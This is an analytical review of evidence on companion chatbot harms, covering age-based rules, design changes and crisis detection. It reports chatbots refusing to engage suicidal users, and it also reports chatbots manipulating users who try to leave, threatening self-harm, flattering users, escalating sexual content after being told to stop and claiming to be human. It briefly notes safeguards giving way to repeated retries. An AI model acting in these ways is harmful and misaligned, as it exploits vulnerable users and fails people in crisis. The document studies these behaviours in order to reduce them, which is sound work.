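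A slight harm to most users is a reason to change the product for everyone. If chatbots instead seriously harm one person in 500 and leave the rest unharmed or better off, the right response depends largely on whether anyone can identify those people in advance, by their age or in some other way.

### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would need to last at least a year, because the worry is about relationships that deepen over months. Researchers would recruit adults who were interested in a companion app but had not yet used one, then randomly give some of them free access at once and ask the others to wait, perhaps for payment. A third group could get regular contact with a human peer, which would show what people give up if they choose a chatbot instead.

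The researchers would struggle to keep the waiting group away from chatbots for a year, since nearly everyone has access to ChatGPT or something like it. They would therefore have to record what people in every group used. They should also compare the groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instructions. Otherwise they would again be comparing people who chose to use a companion with people who chose not to.

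Every month, participants would report their loneliness, time with other people and dependence on the chatbot, so that researchers could see which changed first. The researchers would also need several ways to contact each person, because if heavy users dropped out at the rate they did in the Character.AI study, even a perfectly randomised trial could produce the wrong result.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to finish. With 30% dropout, that means recruiting about 2,250 per group, which a well-funded university team could manage. Detecting rare harms would take far more people. If severe dependence affected 0.15% of one group and 0.3% of the other, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, which would probably require an operator's help.

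Existing users need a separate trial, because stopping may not simply reverse the effects of starting. Someone who has relied on a companion for three years might feel worse without it at first, even if they would have been better off never using it. The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues is a good model, but researchers would have to extend it to several months, recruit people who use chatbots for company, let participants cut down gradually, and support anyone whose only source of comfort was the chatbot.

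## Does age show who is at risk?

Age is at best a rough guide to which users a chatbot will harm. Younger teenagers may well face more danger than adults do, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. Mental illness, isolation and a person's reasons for using a chatbot also seem to matter, for minors and adults alike. The best argument for an age cutoff is therefore that an operator can apply it without judging anyone's state of mind.

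### Comparing minors with adults

No published study appears to have measured the same harm in minors and adults who use the same product. The closest evidence is a comparison of news stories. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health had reportedly worsened after they used a chatbot. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults under 65.

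This doesn't show that minors are at greater risk. Chung and colleagues counted articles, so a boy's death covered by five newspapers would count five times, and they had no figures for how many minors or adults use chatbots. Most of the coverage followed lawsuits, and bereaved parents are probably more likely to sue than the family of a teenager who recovers. The products also differed, since all ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, while two-thirds of those about ChatGPT concerned adults. Chung and colleagues warn against treating these patterns as differences in risk, but *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites their review in a table that lists adolescents among the reported risk factors.

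Surveys of teenagers provide better evidence that age matters. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of 3,466 US adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones, possibly because they more readily treat a chatbot as a person. *I am here for you* (2025) cites research in which children under 15 sometimes described chatbots as friends similar to their human friends. But the survey included no adults, so the risk could keep falling after 18 or level off by 16.

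One survey asked minors and adults the same question, but it measured use, not harm. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous, compared with 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. If each year of age was about equally represented, roughly 7% of those aged 12 to 17 had done so, which would make the young adults about three times as likely as the adolescents to have sought this kind of help.

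Other research on teenagers has no adult comparison group. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The posts described chatbots replacing friends, trouble stopping, and grief when a company changed a character. Adults describe the same problems, which suggests that the problems don't depend on being young. But similar stories can't show that the problems are equally common in teenagers and adults.

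Because of this gap, neither supporters nor opponents of a minor-only rule can show whether minors are in more danger than adults, or by how much. An operator could do much to settle this by splitting estimates like OpenAI's by age group. It would need to compare people who use chatbots about equally often, since teenagers may use them more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2025 survey in which 28% of teenagers used chatbots daily. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.3% of adults surveyed in spring 2025 used AI daily.

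### Other predictors of risk

Most research on other predictors shows who uses chatbots heavily or for comfort, not who comes to harm. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them by questionnaire for early signs of psychosis, such as fleeting hallucinations or a preoccupation with odd beliefs. A high score is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* looked at which US adults turn to AI for mental health support.

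The table gives the main results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the number of people it applies to divided by the number it doesn't apply to, and an odds ratio of 2 means one group's odds are twice the other's.

| Predictor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High psychosis screening score | Uses AI several times a day | 2.56 |
| High psychosis screening score | Has six or more AI conversations a day | 2.10 |
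| High psychosis screening score | Thinks of AI as a therapist | About 3 |
| Moderate to severe depression or anxiety symptoms | Uses AI for mental health support | 1.71 |
| Daily AI use | Has at least moderate depression | 1.29 |

People with high psychosis scores were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who used it did so more often and were more likely to see it as a friend, therapist or partner. Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences involving AI, such as using it in ways that reinforced paranoid beliefs. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the high scorers reported each experience. Since everyone answered only once, the symptoms could have led to the heavy use or the other way round.

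No comparable figure exists for people already diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The Danish study that Petrova describes found harm among psychiatric patients, but it had no comparison group of people without a mental illness. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found no overall link between having suicidal thoughts and using AI for support. An operator that monitored only the people who use its chatbot for support could therefore miss many suicidal users.

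*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, links emotional dependence to low self-esteem, social anxiety and anxious attachment (a tendency to fear rejection and seek reassurance). A strong wish for company may also matter. Guingrich and Graziano linked it to seeing the chatbot as more human, though that isn't evidence of harm.

Some of the same predictors appear in teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because distressed people used it for company or escape. *I am here for you* reports that a chatbot with a warm, relational style appealed most to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. An isolated, depressed 40-year-old could easily be in more danger than a contented 16-year-old with close friends.

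An operator can see heavy use more easily than any of these traits, and heavy use tends to last. In the Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues found that people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start were still using chatbots 0.43 standard deviations more intensively a year later. These heavy users were not especially young, and among adults who started at the same level, older participants used chatbots slightly more intensively at the end of the year than younger ones.

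Frequent use is a poor way to identify vulnerable people. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 113 people used AI several times a day, and only 53 of them had high psychosis scores. A rule based on frequent use would have wrongly flagged the other 60 and missed 188 (78%) of the 241 AI users with high scores.

### Why similar users have different outcomes

Strong attachment to a chatbot doesn't reliably identify lonely people either. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey answers from 467 adults who used AI socially. They sorted these people into five groups by how useful and enriching they found the chatbot, how close they felt to it, how much it had become part of their sense of self, and whether they thought it could feel. The groups ranged from people who treated it as an object to people who had an intimate bond with it.

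The most bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, while the most detached group averaged 4.05. But group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness. It explained 34% of the variation in how connected and cared for people felt, though this figure is less impressive because people answered questions about how talking to the AI affected those feelings. Weekly hours of use did not significantly predict either outcome.

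This result is a reason not to assume that anyone who loves a chatbot is lonely. It doesn't show that a close bond with a chatbot cures loneliness. People who already had good relationships might also bond more easily with a chatbot, and the most bonded group contained only about 30 people.

Interviews give a better idea of why outcomes differ. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI, most of them women aged 18 to 34 from one Chinese-language platform. It argues that a chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. One woman recreated a violent former partner as a chatbot and gradually turned the character into a supportive guide. She said she became calmer at work and more confident. Another woman said she had grown more selfish and less tolerant of her friends. Her therapist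 had first suggested talking to AI and later advised her not to rely on it so much. Both women were between 25 and 34, so age can't explain the difference, but they used different apps, which may have contributed.

The amplifier theory is plausible, but these interviews can't test it because Pang and colleagues didn't measure anyone's mental health before the relationship began. If someone did badly, it is easy to decide afterwards that they must have brought a bad pattern with them. A chatbot can also help and harm the same person. One man said talking to his AI partner had helped him heal from bullying at school, but admitted he had become less motivated to see friends and family.

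Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, similarly propose that delusions can arise when a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If they are right, a fixed list of people at risk will not be enough, because someone who is safe with one chatbot could be in danger with another.

### Adults aged 18 to 25

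Psychosis is the strongest reason to doubt that protection should end at 18. Buck and Maheux note that the early symptoms that precede schizophrenia and related disorders typically appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties. A rule that covers only minors therefore stops protecting people during the period when many of them first become ill. In the survey, 28% of the young adults who had used AI scored above the cutoff for elevated risk. Most of this group will never develop a psychotic disorder, but neither they nor an operator can know in advance who will.

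More reassuringly, the young adults surveyed in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) on average disagreed with the statements that current questionnaires use to measure dependence on AI. This could mean that few of them were dependent, or that the questionnaires don't capture dependence as young people experience it.

Perlis and colleagues found no significant link between daily AI use and depression at ages 18 to 24. The odds ratio was 1.32 at ages 25 to 44 and 1.54 at ages 45 to 64. This breakdown doesn't support the abstract's statement that the link was stronger "particularly among younger users". However, the youngest group included only 214 daily users, so the survey could have missed a modest link at those ages. The survey also covered every kind of AI use, not just companionship.

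Lawmakers could raise the age threshold to 21 or 25, which would cover more of the years when psychosis tends to begin. But the adults this would affect can vote, marry and sign contracts, and parental authority no longer justifies restricting them. Strict limits on a 24-year-old would need evidence of risk, and there is still little of it.

### Older people with cognitive decline

A 76-year-old stroke survivor died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot. His death shows a different weakness in rules that protect only people under 18. He was at risk because of his condition and what the chatbot told him, and such rules would not have covered him.

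Few older people seem to use chatbots heavily now. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 3.7% of people aged 65 and over used AI daily, compared with 14.2% of those aged 25 to 44. News coverage of harm to older people is also rare. Only one of the 71 news articles in the study by Chung and colleagues was about someone aged 65 or over. But harm to people with dementia may be more likely to go unreported, because they may not remember the conversation or realise that anything went wrong.

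An upper age limit would be a bad solution. Most people in their seventies can decide for themselves whether to talk to a chatbot, and some people develop dementia in their fifties. Time spent chatting wouldn't identify those who need help either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use chatbots a similar amount can enjoy them casually or rely on them much more deeply.

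Relatives and clinicians are better placed to notice a decline. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians discuss with patients a "digital safety care plan" that would restrict access to chatbots during acute psychosis. A similar plan might suit someone with early dementia, who could help write it while still able. Such a plan would not help a person who lives alone and has no diagnosis.

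### The practical case for using age

The best argument for still using age is that a legal rule needs a criterion people can check, even if it tracks risk imperfectly. A person can prove their date of birth, and a court can verify it years later. Legislatures already use age this way for driving, drinking and voting. Both the user and the operator also know when an age rule will stop applying.

A rule based on mental health would be much more intrusive than one based on age. If the law restricted companion chatbots for people with schizophrenia, operators would have to collect diagnoses, and some people might avoid seeing a doctor to keep their companion. Adults who were able to choose for themselves would lose access because of a diagnosis. Age rules avoid these problems, and they don't single out a permanent minority, because everyone is young at some point.

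This is a good argument against sorting adults by diagnosis, but a weaker one against all-user rules, which need neither a diagnosis nor a date of birth. Age is also harder to observe online than in person, since an operator has to ask for proof or make an estimate that may be wrong. Age checks may still be a bad approach even though they are familiar, and Ambrose criticises lawmakers for copying age verification from social media bills, where she thinks it has been ineffective.

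An example with invented numbers shows how much harm an age rule could miss. Suppose a companion app has 100 million users and minors are three times as likely as adults to suffer serious harm.

| Invented figures | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 90 million |
| Risk of serious harm per year | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People harmed per year | 3,000 | 9,000 |

Even a rule that perfectly protected minors, but only minors, would leave 9,000 of the 12,000 people unprotected, because adults far outnumber minors. Minors would make up half of those harmed only if their risk were nine times that of adults.

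Suppose a strict minor-only rule prevents half of the harm to minors, or 1,500 cases a year. A milder all-user rule that prevents only a fifth of the harm in each group would prevent 2,400. But the minor-only rule would restrict about 6,700 people for each case it prevented, and the all-user rule about 42,000. The all-user rule would also leave 900 more minors harmed. Combining the strict rule for minors with the mild one for adults would prevent 3,300 cases, more than either rule alone. The case for including adults would depend on how much 90 million people minded the restriction.

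## Can changes to the chatbot's behaviour make attachment safer?

Operators could make attachment somewhat safer with little loss to users. The clearest case is for stopping chatbots from pleading with people not to leave, because experiments show that such pleas keep people talking without adding to their enjoyment. Making a chatbot less affectionate also reduces attachment. There is much less evidence that either change prevents serious harm, and several popular remedies, including reminders that the chatbot is not human, are based mostly on assumption.

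### Pleas when the user tries to leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real chats, and more often in long conversations.

Claypool's figure of 37.4% manipulative replies comes from this study. The researchers had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion app and then say it was leaving. Two researchers classified the app's reply. Manipulation appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, produced none. The 37.4% figure excludes Flourish, and the share across all 1,200 replies is 31%. Flourish shows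 that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without manipulation, although a four-message exchange provides little evidence of how any app treats someone after a year.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye followed by one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to quit such an app. The two experiments used slightly different plain goodbyes.

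| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

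The paper's headline claim is that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times. That multiple is large because people who got a plain goodbye hardly stayed at all. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds, out of curiosity. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of plea to stay, while enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a plea, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to go.

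Spending an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot is not a serious harm, and the experiments didn't measure loneliness, sleep or dependence. The harm might be much greater for someone who hears such a plea every night from a companion they love. The case for banning these pleas doesn't require proof of that, because they work against what users say they want.

Interviews show what the pleas can be like in a real relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories in a diary. When one woman wanted to leave a character that had become possessive and criticised her clothes, it threatened to kill itself. She said the threat scared her even though she knew it wasn't real, and she is now afraid to try another AI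 relationship. After her companion's emotional farewell, another woman began to doubt her decision to delete Replika.

A user created the possessive character, basing it on a mentally ill man in a novel, so its threat may have come from the character's description rather than a company's plan to keep a customer. Operators can still require every character, whatever its description, to accept a goodbye, ask nothing further and never threaten self-harm. The same rule should apply when someone deletes the app. The study had only 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how often such threats occur.

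### Claims to have feelings and needs

A companion that claims to be lonely gives the user a reason to look after it, so attachment can grow from the user's kindness as well as from a need for comfort. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another told his companion he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved.

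The best evidence on such claims comes from Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Their warmer chatbots expressed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user. These versions increased attachment and raised participants' belief that AI is actually conscious by about five points on a 100-point scale. The researchers changed all these behaviours together, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

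Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest one, which people seemed to find excessive. An operator that made an extremely affectionate companion less warm could therefore make people more attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the chatbot people were most attached to, and models had been getting warmer by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

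Extreme coldness also had a drawback. When participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the trial, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of those with the other versions. A safer companion would probably be warm but make no demands. Namvarpour and colleagues, who studied teenagers, recommend that chatbots show empathy, be honest about what they are, and express no jealousy or needs that the user has to satisfy. Their advice seems just as suitable for adults, but it is an untested proposal.

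The chatbot would also have to stay within these limits as a conversation develops. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four adults who began with ordinary requests, such as help with homework. In some conversations, the simulated user gradually treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one, a substitute for other people, or all three. The researchers tested eight general-purpose models in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models reinforced the attachment significantly more than in ordinary conversations.

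Models from the same company behaved more like one another than like models from other companies, which suggests that each company's training choices matter. The size of the effect is less certain because the two language models used to score the conversations gave opposite results in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, although they rated mostly the same chatbots as worst.

### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

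Lawmakers like reminders that the chatbot is an AI because they cost little and leave the rest of the product unchanged. These reminders would reduce attachment only if people became attached because they forgot they were talking to an AI, and most people don't forget. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot that argued about policy, in which 98% of the participants who saw no AI label still knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label.

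UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and become more attached. It could also hurt someone who already feels alone. One user in the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", apparently unprompted by a reminder.

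Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that a reminder could lead a suicidal person to want to join the chatbot in its own world. They mention a young person whose final message expressed that wish, but nothing in their account suggests that a reminder caused it. Their paper is a good reason to test reminders before requiring them every few hours, but it isn't evidence that they do more harm than good.

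A notice about what the chatbot is meant to do might work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that in the research on farewells, curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived manipulative intent. A companion app could tell users that its operator earns more when they stay longer. We can only guess whether this would help someone who has loved a companion for a year, but an operator could easily find out by showing different notices to different users.

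Honesty about being an AI still matters for people who have been deceived, like the stroke survivor who set out to meet a Meta chatbot. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that insisted its existence was "simply the truth". A safer chatbot would drop the role and answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asked whether it was an AI.

### Flattery and memory

Flattery can make people rely on a chatbot's judgement. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". After that, she trusted it more and asked for its opinion more often. A chatbot's agreement can also endanger other people. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes a man whose Replika encouraged his existing plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth.

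Making chatbots agree less is probably the remedy with the best theoretical support, since Chandra and colleagues' simulated users became falsely certain less often when fewer replies were sycophantic. There is less evidence from real users. Kirk and colleagues' trial doesn't test this remedy, because it varied the chatbot's warmth, not its willingness to contradict people. A chatbot can be warm without always agreeing, for example by comforting someone after an argument and still asking how the other person saw it. At present, users may have to request this kind of challenge. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports that two of the 20 companion users interviewed described their chatbots as "yes men" that offered criticism only on demand.

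Memory had little effect on attachment when Kirk and colleagues tested it, though it also seems an obvious target because people take it as a sign of care. One young woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days before, which made her feel that he had really listened. Kirk and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of their chatbots access to earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the difference and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, by three points out of 100, but memory had no detectable effect on their wellbeing.

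Among participants whose chatbot couldn't access earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. Removing memory would therefore probably do little to prevent attachment in the first month, though shared history may matter more after several years. It would also take away a feature many users value. Letting people see, correct and delete what the chatbot has stored would be a better default, mainly for privacy and control.

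### Unprompted messages, breaks and human contact

Notifications bring a user back, and follow-up questions keep the conversation going. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her boyfriend when her AI companion messaged her phone to ask why she was with someone else, and added, "I could be better." Another said his companion had cheered him up, and it immediately asked him to describe how much better he felt. These accounts show that the features can intrude on someone's life, but not how much harm they cause. A safer app would send unprompted messages only to people who had opted in, never use them to complain of neglect, and end some replies without a question.

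Break prompts are meant to counter the same pull. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reviews the closest evidence, which comes from research on phones. In a six-week field experiment with 280 people, an app called One Sec made users wait briefly before opening other apps and let them change their minds. They opened those apps 57% less often. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect faded within two weeks.

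These results may not apply to companion chatbots, because opening an app out of habit is different from turning to a confidant after a bad day. But they do suggest that a pause before a conversation could work better than repeated interruptions during it. A reminder after three hours would also come too late for many of the heavy users in the Character.AI survey, most of whom spent less than three hours a day on the app.

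The benefit of having chatbots encourage human contact is also mostly assumed. Zhao and colleagues showed that people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others slightly more, but the researchers didn't test what happens when a chatbot suggests calling a friend. A chatbot can easily encourage attachment to itself while supporting human contact. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed, but added, "until then, you always have me."

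Telling people to seek company doesn't help if they turn to AI because they are afraid of being a burden. The chatbot might do more good by helping them write a short message to a particular friend. Even a kind suggestion like this could hurt someone who has nobody, and details of a local group or a telephone befriending service would be more useful to them.

### Romantic and sexual escalation

Some chatbots initiate romance. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was using a general-purpose chatbot to write an essay about a topic they had discussed. It ended the essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, it invited her to begin a relationship, and she happily accepted. Other participants described unwanted advances from their companions. One said hers turned every topic towards sex and, when she objected, told her that this was part of its nature. Another repeatedly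 told her companion to stop, but each time it apologised and then started again.

Eom and colleagues heard similar complaints from adults on other platforms. One participant used a Nomi companion to work through difficult emotions, until it began expressing a sexual fetish and continued despite instructions to stop. The user deleted it after two or three weeks. Another participant had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning.

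Researchers have found such behaviour well beyond a few interviews. According to Singh and colleagues, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) sorted 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users' conversations with Replika into six kinds of harmful behaviour. These were violations of the relationship, harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, false information and invasion of privacy.

The collection is a valuable catalogue, but it can't show how often Replika behaved badly. Users chose which excerpts to share, averaging between three and four each, and people are more likely to post a shocking reply than a dull one. The excerpts also can't show what happened to the users afterwards, and they provide little evidence about newer models.

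One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, by contrast, chose an app because it could make explicit pictures. A safer version would therefore keep sexual content off until an adult turned it on, and a single request to stop would end it until the user said otherwise. Chen and Hiniker also recommend that a companion match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. That would protect people from unwanted advances, but not those who escalate on their own. The simulated users in *CoMPASS* did escalate, and a chatbot that matched them would have escalated too. A companion should sometimes hold back, particularly when a user talks about giving up other people.

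### When protection does the harm

Safety features can distress the people they are meant to protect. In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed adults from AI companionship communities on Reddit. One ChatGPT user said that when the service moved a conversation into a safety mode, the tone changed sharply and a blue badge appeared. The user "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling" and later filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI. Another participant said filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health.

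Some participants accepted certain kinds of protection. One supported intervention in cases of suicide but objected to restrictions that "neuter the personality" of the companion. Another preferred the fixed notices in Google's Gemini, which added a warning without changing how the chatbot spoke. The interviews probably overstate the harm, because everyone was still using a companion and people whom an interruption had helped may have had less reason to complain. But operators can easily respect the preference for a steady tone, for example by adding a crisis line to a warm reply.

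Users also described grief when a company changed or withdrew a model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o three months before the interviews, and one participant, a therapist, said the removal felt like the companion "being ripped out of my arms". Another said the replacement had no warmth, and admitted being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. A third spent a stressful week trying to restore a Kindroid companion after an update.

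This grief may be evidence that the attachment was unhealthy, that the company was careless, or both. A company that has encouraged reliance for years shouldn't end it overnight. Twenty interviews can't show how many users grieve or for how long.

Eom and colleagues call for notice of major changes, a way to appeal against safety interventions, and a right for users to take their data elsewhere. A careful withdrawal would build on these. The operator would:

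- announce the date weeks ahead and give the real reason, even if the reason is cost
- keep the old and new versions running side by side for a while
- let users download their conversations and the companion's description in a form that another service can read
- allow a last conversation, in which the companion doesn't beg to be saved
- offer help from a person to anyone who is badly distressed.

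The last conversation with a chatbot matters to many people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, although it took extra time and they had used the chatbot for only a month. Those who said goodbye were much sadder about parting than those who didn't.

These steps can conflict with safety. If a model is reinforcing users' delusions, a longer notice period prolongs their exposure, and downloaded records could help someone rebuild the same companion on a service with weaker safeguards. An operator might then remove the dangerous behaviour immediately and phase out the rest of the product slowly. A company that has run out of money may be unable to do any of this, so it would need to plan while it is still solvent.

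### Whether a healthier product keeps its users

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which tend to grow with use. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her and she would have to win him back. The argument quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay. The company profited from these quarrels, but the study can't show that anyone designed them for that purpose.

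The farewell experiments only partly support the claim, sometimes made by companies, that people will stay with a product that is good for them. People said they would be much more inclined to quit an app whose chatbot answered a goodbye by pretending to grab them or claiming to need them, so an operator has a commercial reason to drop those replies. But replies hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people longest and made them no more inclined to quit, because customers don't leave over manipulation they don't notice.

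Kirk and colleagues' results are also mixed. Participants found the warm chatbots no more helpful than the cold ones, and the warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank, partly because people gradually came to like the cold ones more. But the warm chatbots never fell behind in engagement. They also left participants with a stronger wish for AI companionship, which would matter more to a company that sells subscriptions. A healthier companion would probably keep many contented customers but lose some of the most attached ones, who may also pay the most.

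Part of the problem may come from how companies measure success. The user ratings they train their models on usually cover single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. An operator could instead ask users after a month whether they were glad they had spent the time, and train on those answers. It could also test plain goodbyes on a random group of customers and check six months later who still subscribed and how they were doing. If the healthier version kept its users, the company would have reason to adopt it without a law. If it didn't, Bernstein's worry about competition would be justified, and an industry-wide rule would help most against the hooks that users don't notice.

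## Can a service recognise an adult in crisis and respond well?

The best general-purpose chatbots now recognise most explicit statements about suicide and refer the user to a helpline. They are less reliable when someone only hints at suicide or when the conversation is long, and dedicated companion apps have done much worse in tests. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what the chatbot writes, so it can't show whether the user then gets help.

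### What happens to one message

A man might spend weeks telling a chatbot about losing his job and his marriage. Then one night, without mentioning suicide, he might write that he has put his papers in order so that his sister won't have to.

The operator's software first has to detect a message that suggests a crisis. A common method is to use a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes one for its chatbot Claude that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenes about suicide. A classifier that looks for explicit statements could easily miss a hint. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, who had a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later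 wrote only in code, Ash's classifier didn't react.

Earlier messages can clarify a hint that someone is in crisis. ChatGPT now keeps "safety summaries", short notes about past warning signs that it can use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), recent updates improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so many responses could still be unsafe. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain mistakes, and a mistake could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal when they aren't.

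Even if the classifier catches the man's hint, the chatbot still has to reply well. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models and found that risky replies came mainly from overlooking what the user had disclosed, but also from refusing to engage. The models may turn suicidal people away through the same internal mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. John Torous, a psychiatrist quoted by Crisis Now, says a chatbot's usual answer to someone in crisis amounts to "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". In the study, telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Giving them a response protocol developed by clinicians reduced both risk and refusals.

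An operator may also switch the conversation to a more careful model, as OpenAI does. The chatbot's manner would then change at a very bad moment for the man. The ChatGPT user who told Eom and colleagues that the switch felt stigmatising also said it felt "like a punishment". Safeguards can also fail. Another participant said some services refuse a request several times and then comply if the user keeps pressing retry, though he was talking about content restrictions in general.

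Once a service recognises a crisis, it can refer the person to a helpline. In the United States, ChatGPT directs people to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. Claude's website shows a banner with local services from ThroughLine, a company whose list covers more than 170 countries. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* says that its chatbot Pi also uses ThroughLine and interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide. The person may ignore the number, or the chatbot may later undermine its own advice. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

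A human may never see a conversation in which a user is in crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI's staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. The company didn't refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. In the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, his parents allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. If that is right, and ChatGPT also kept directing him to help, as OpenAI says, a service can detect risk and refer a user to help many times without anyone stepping in.

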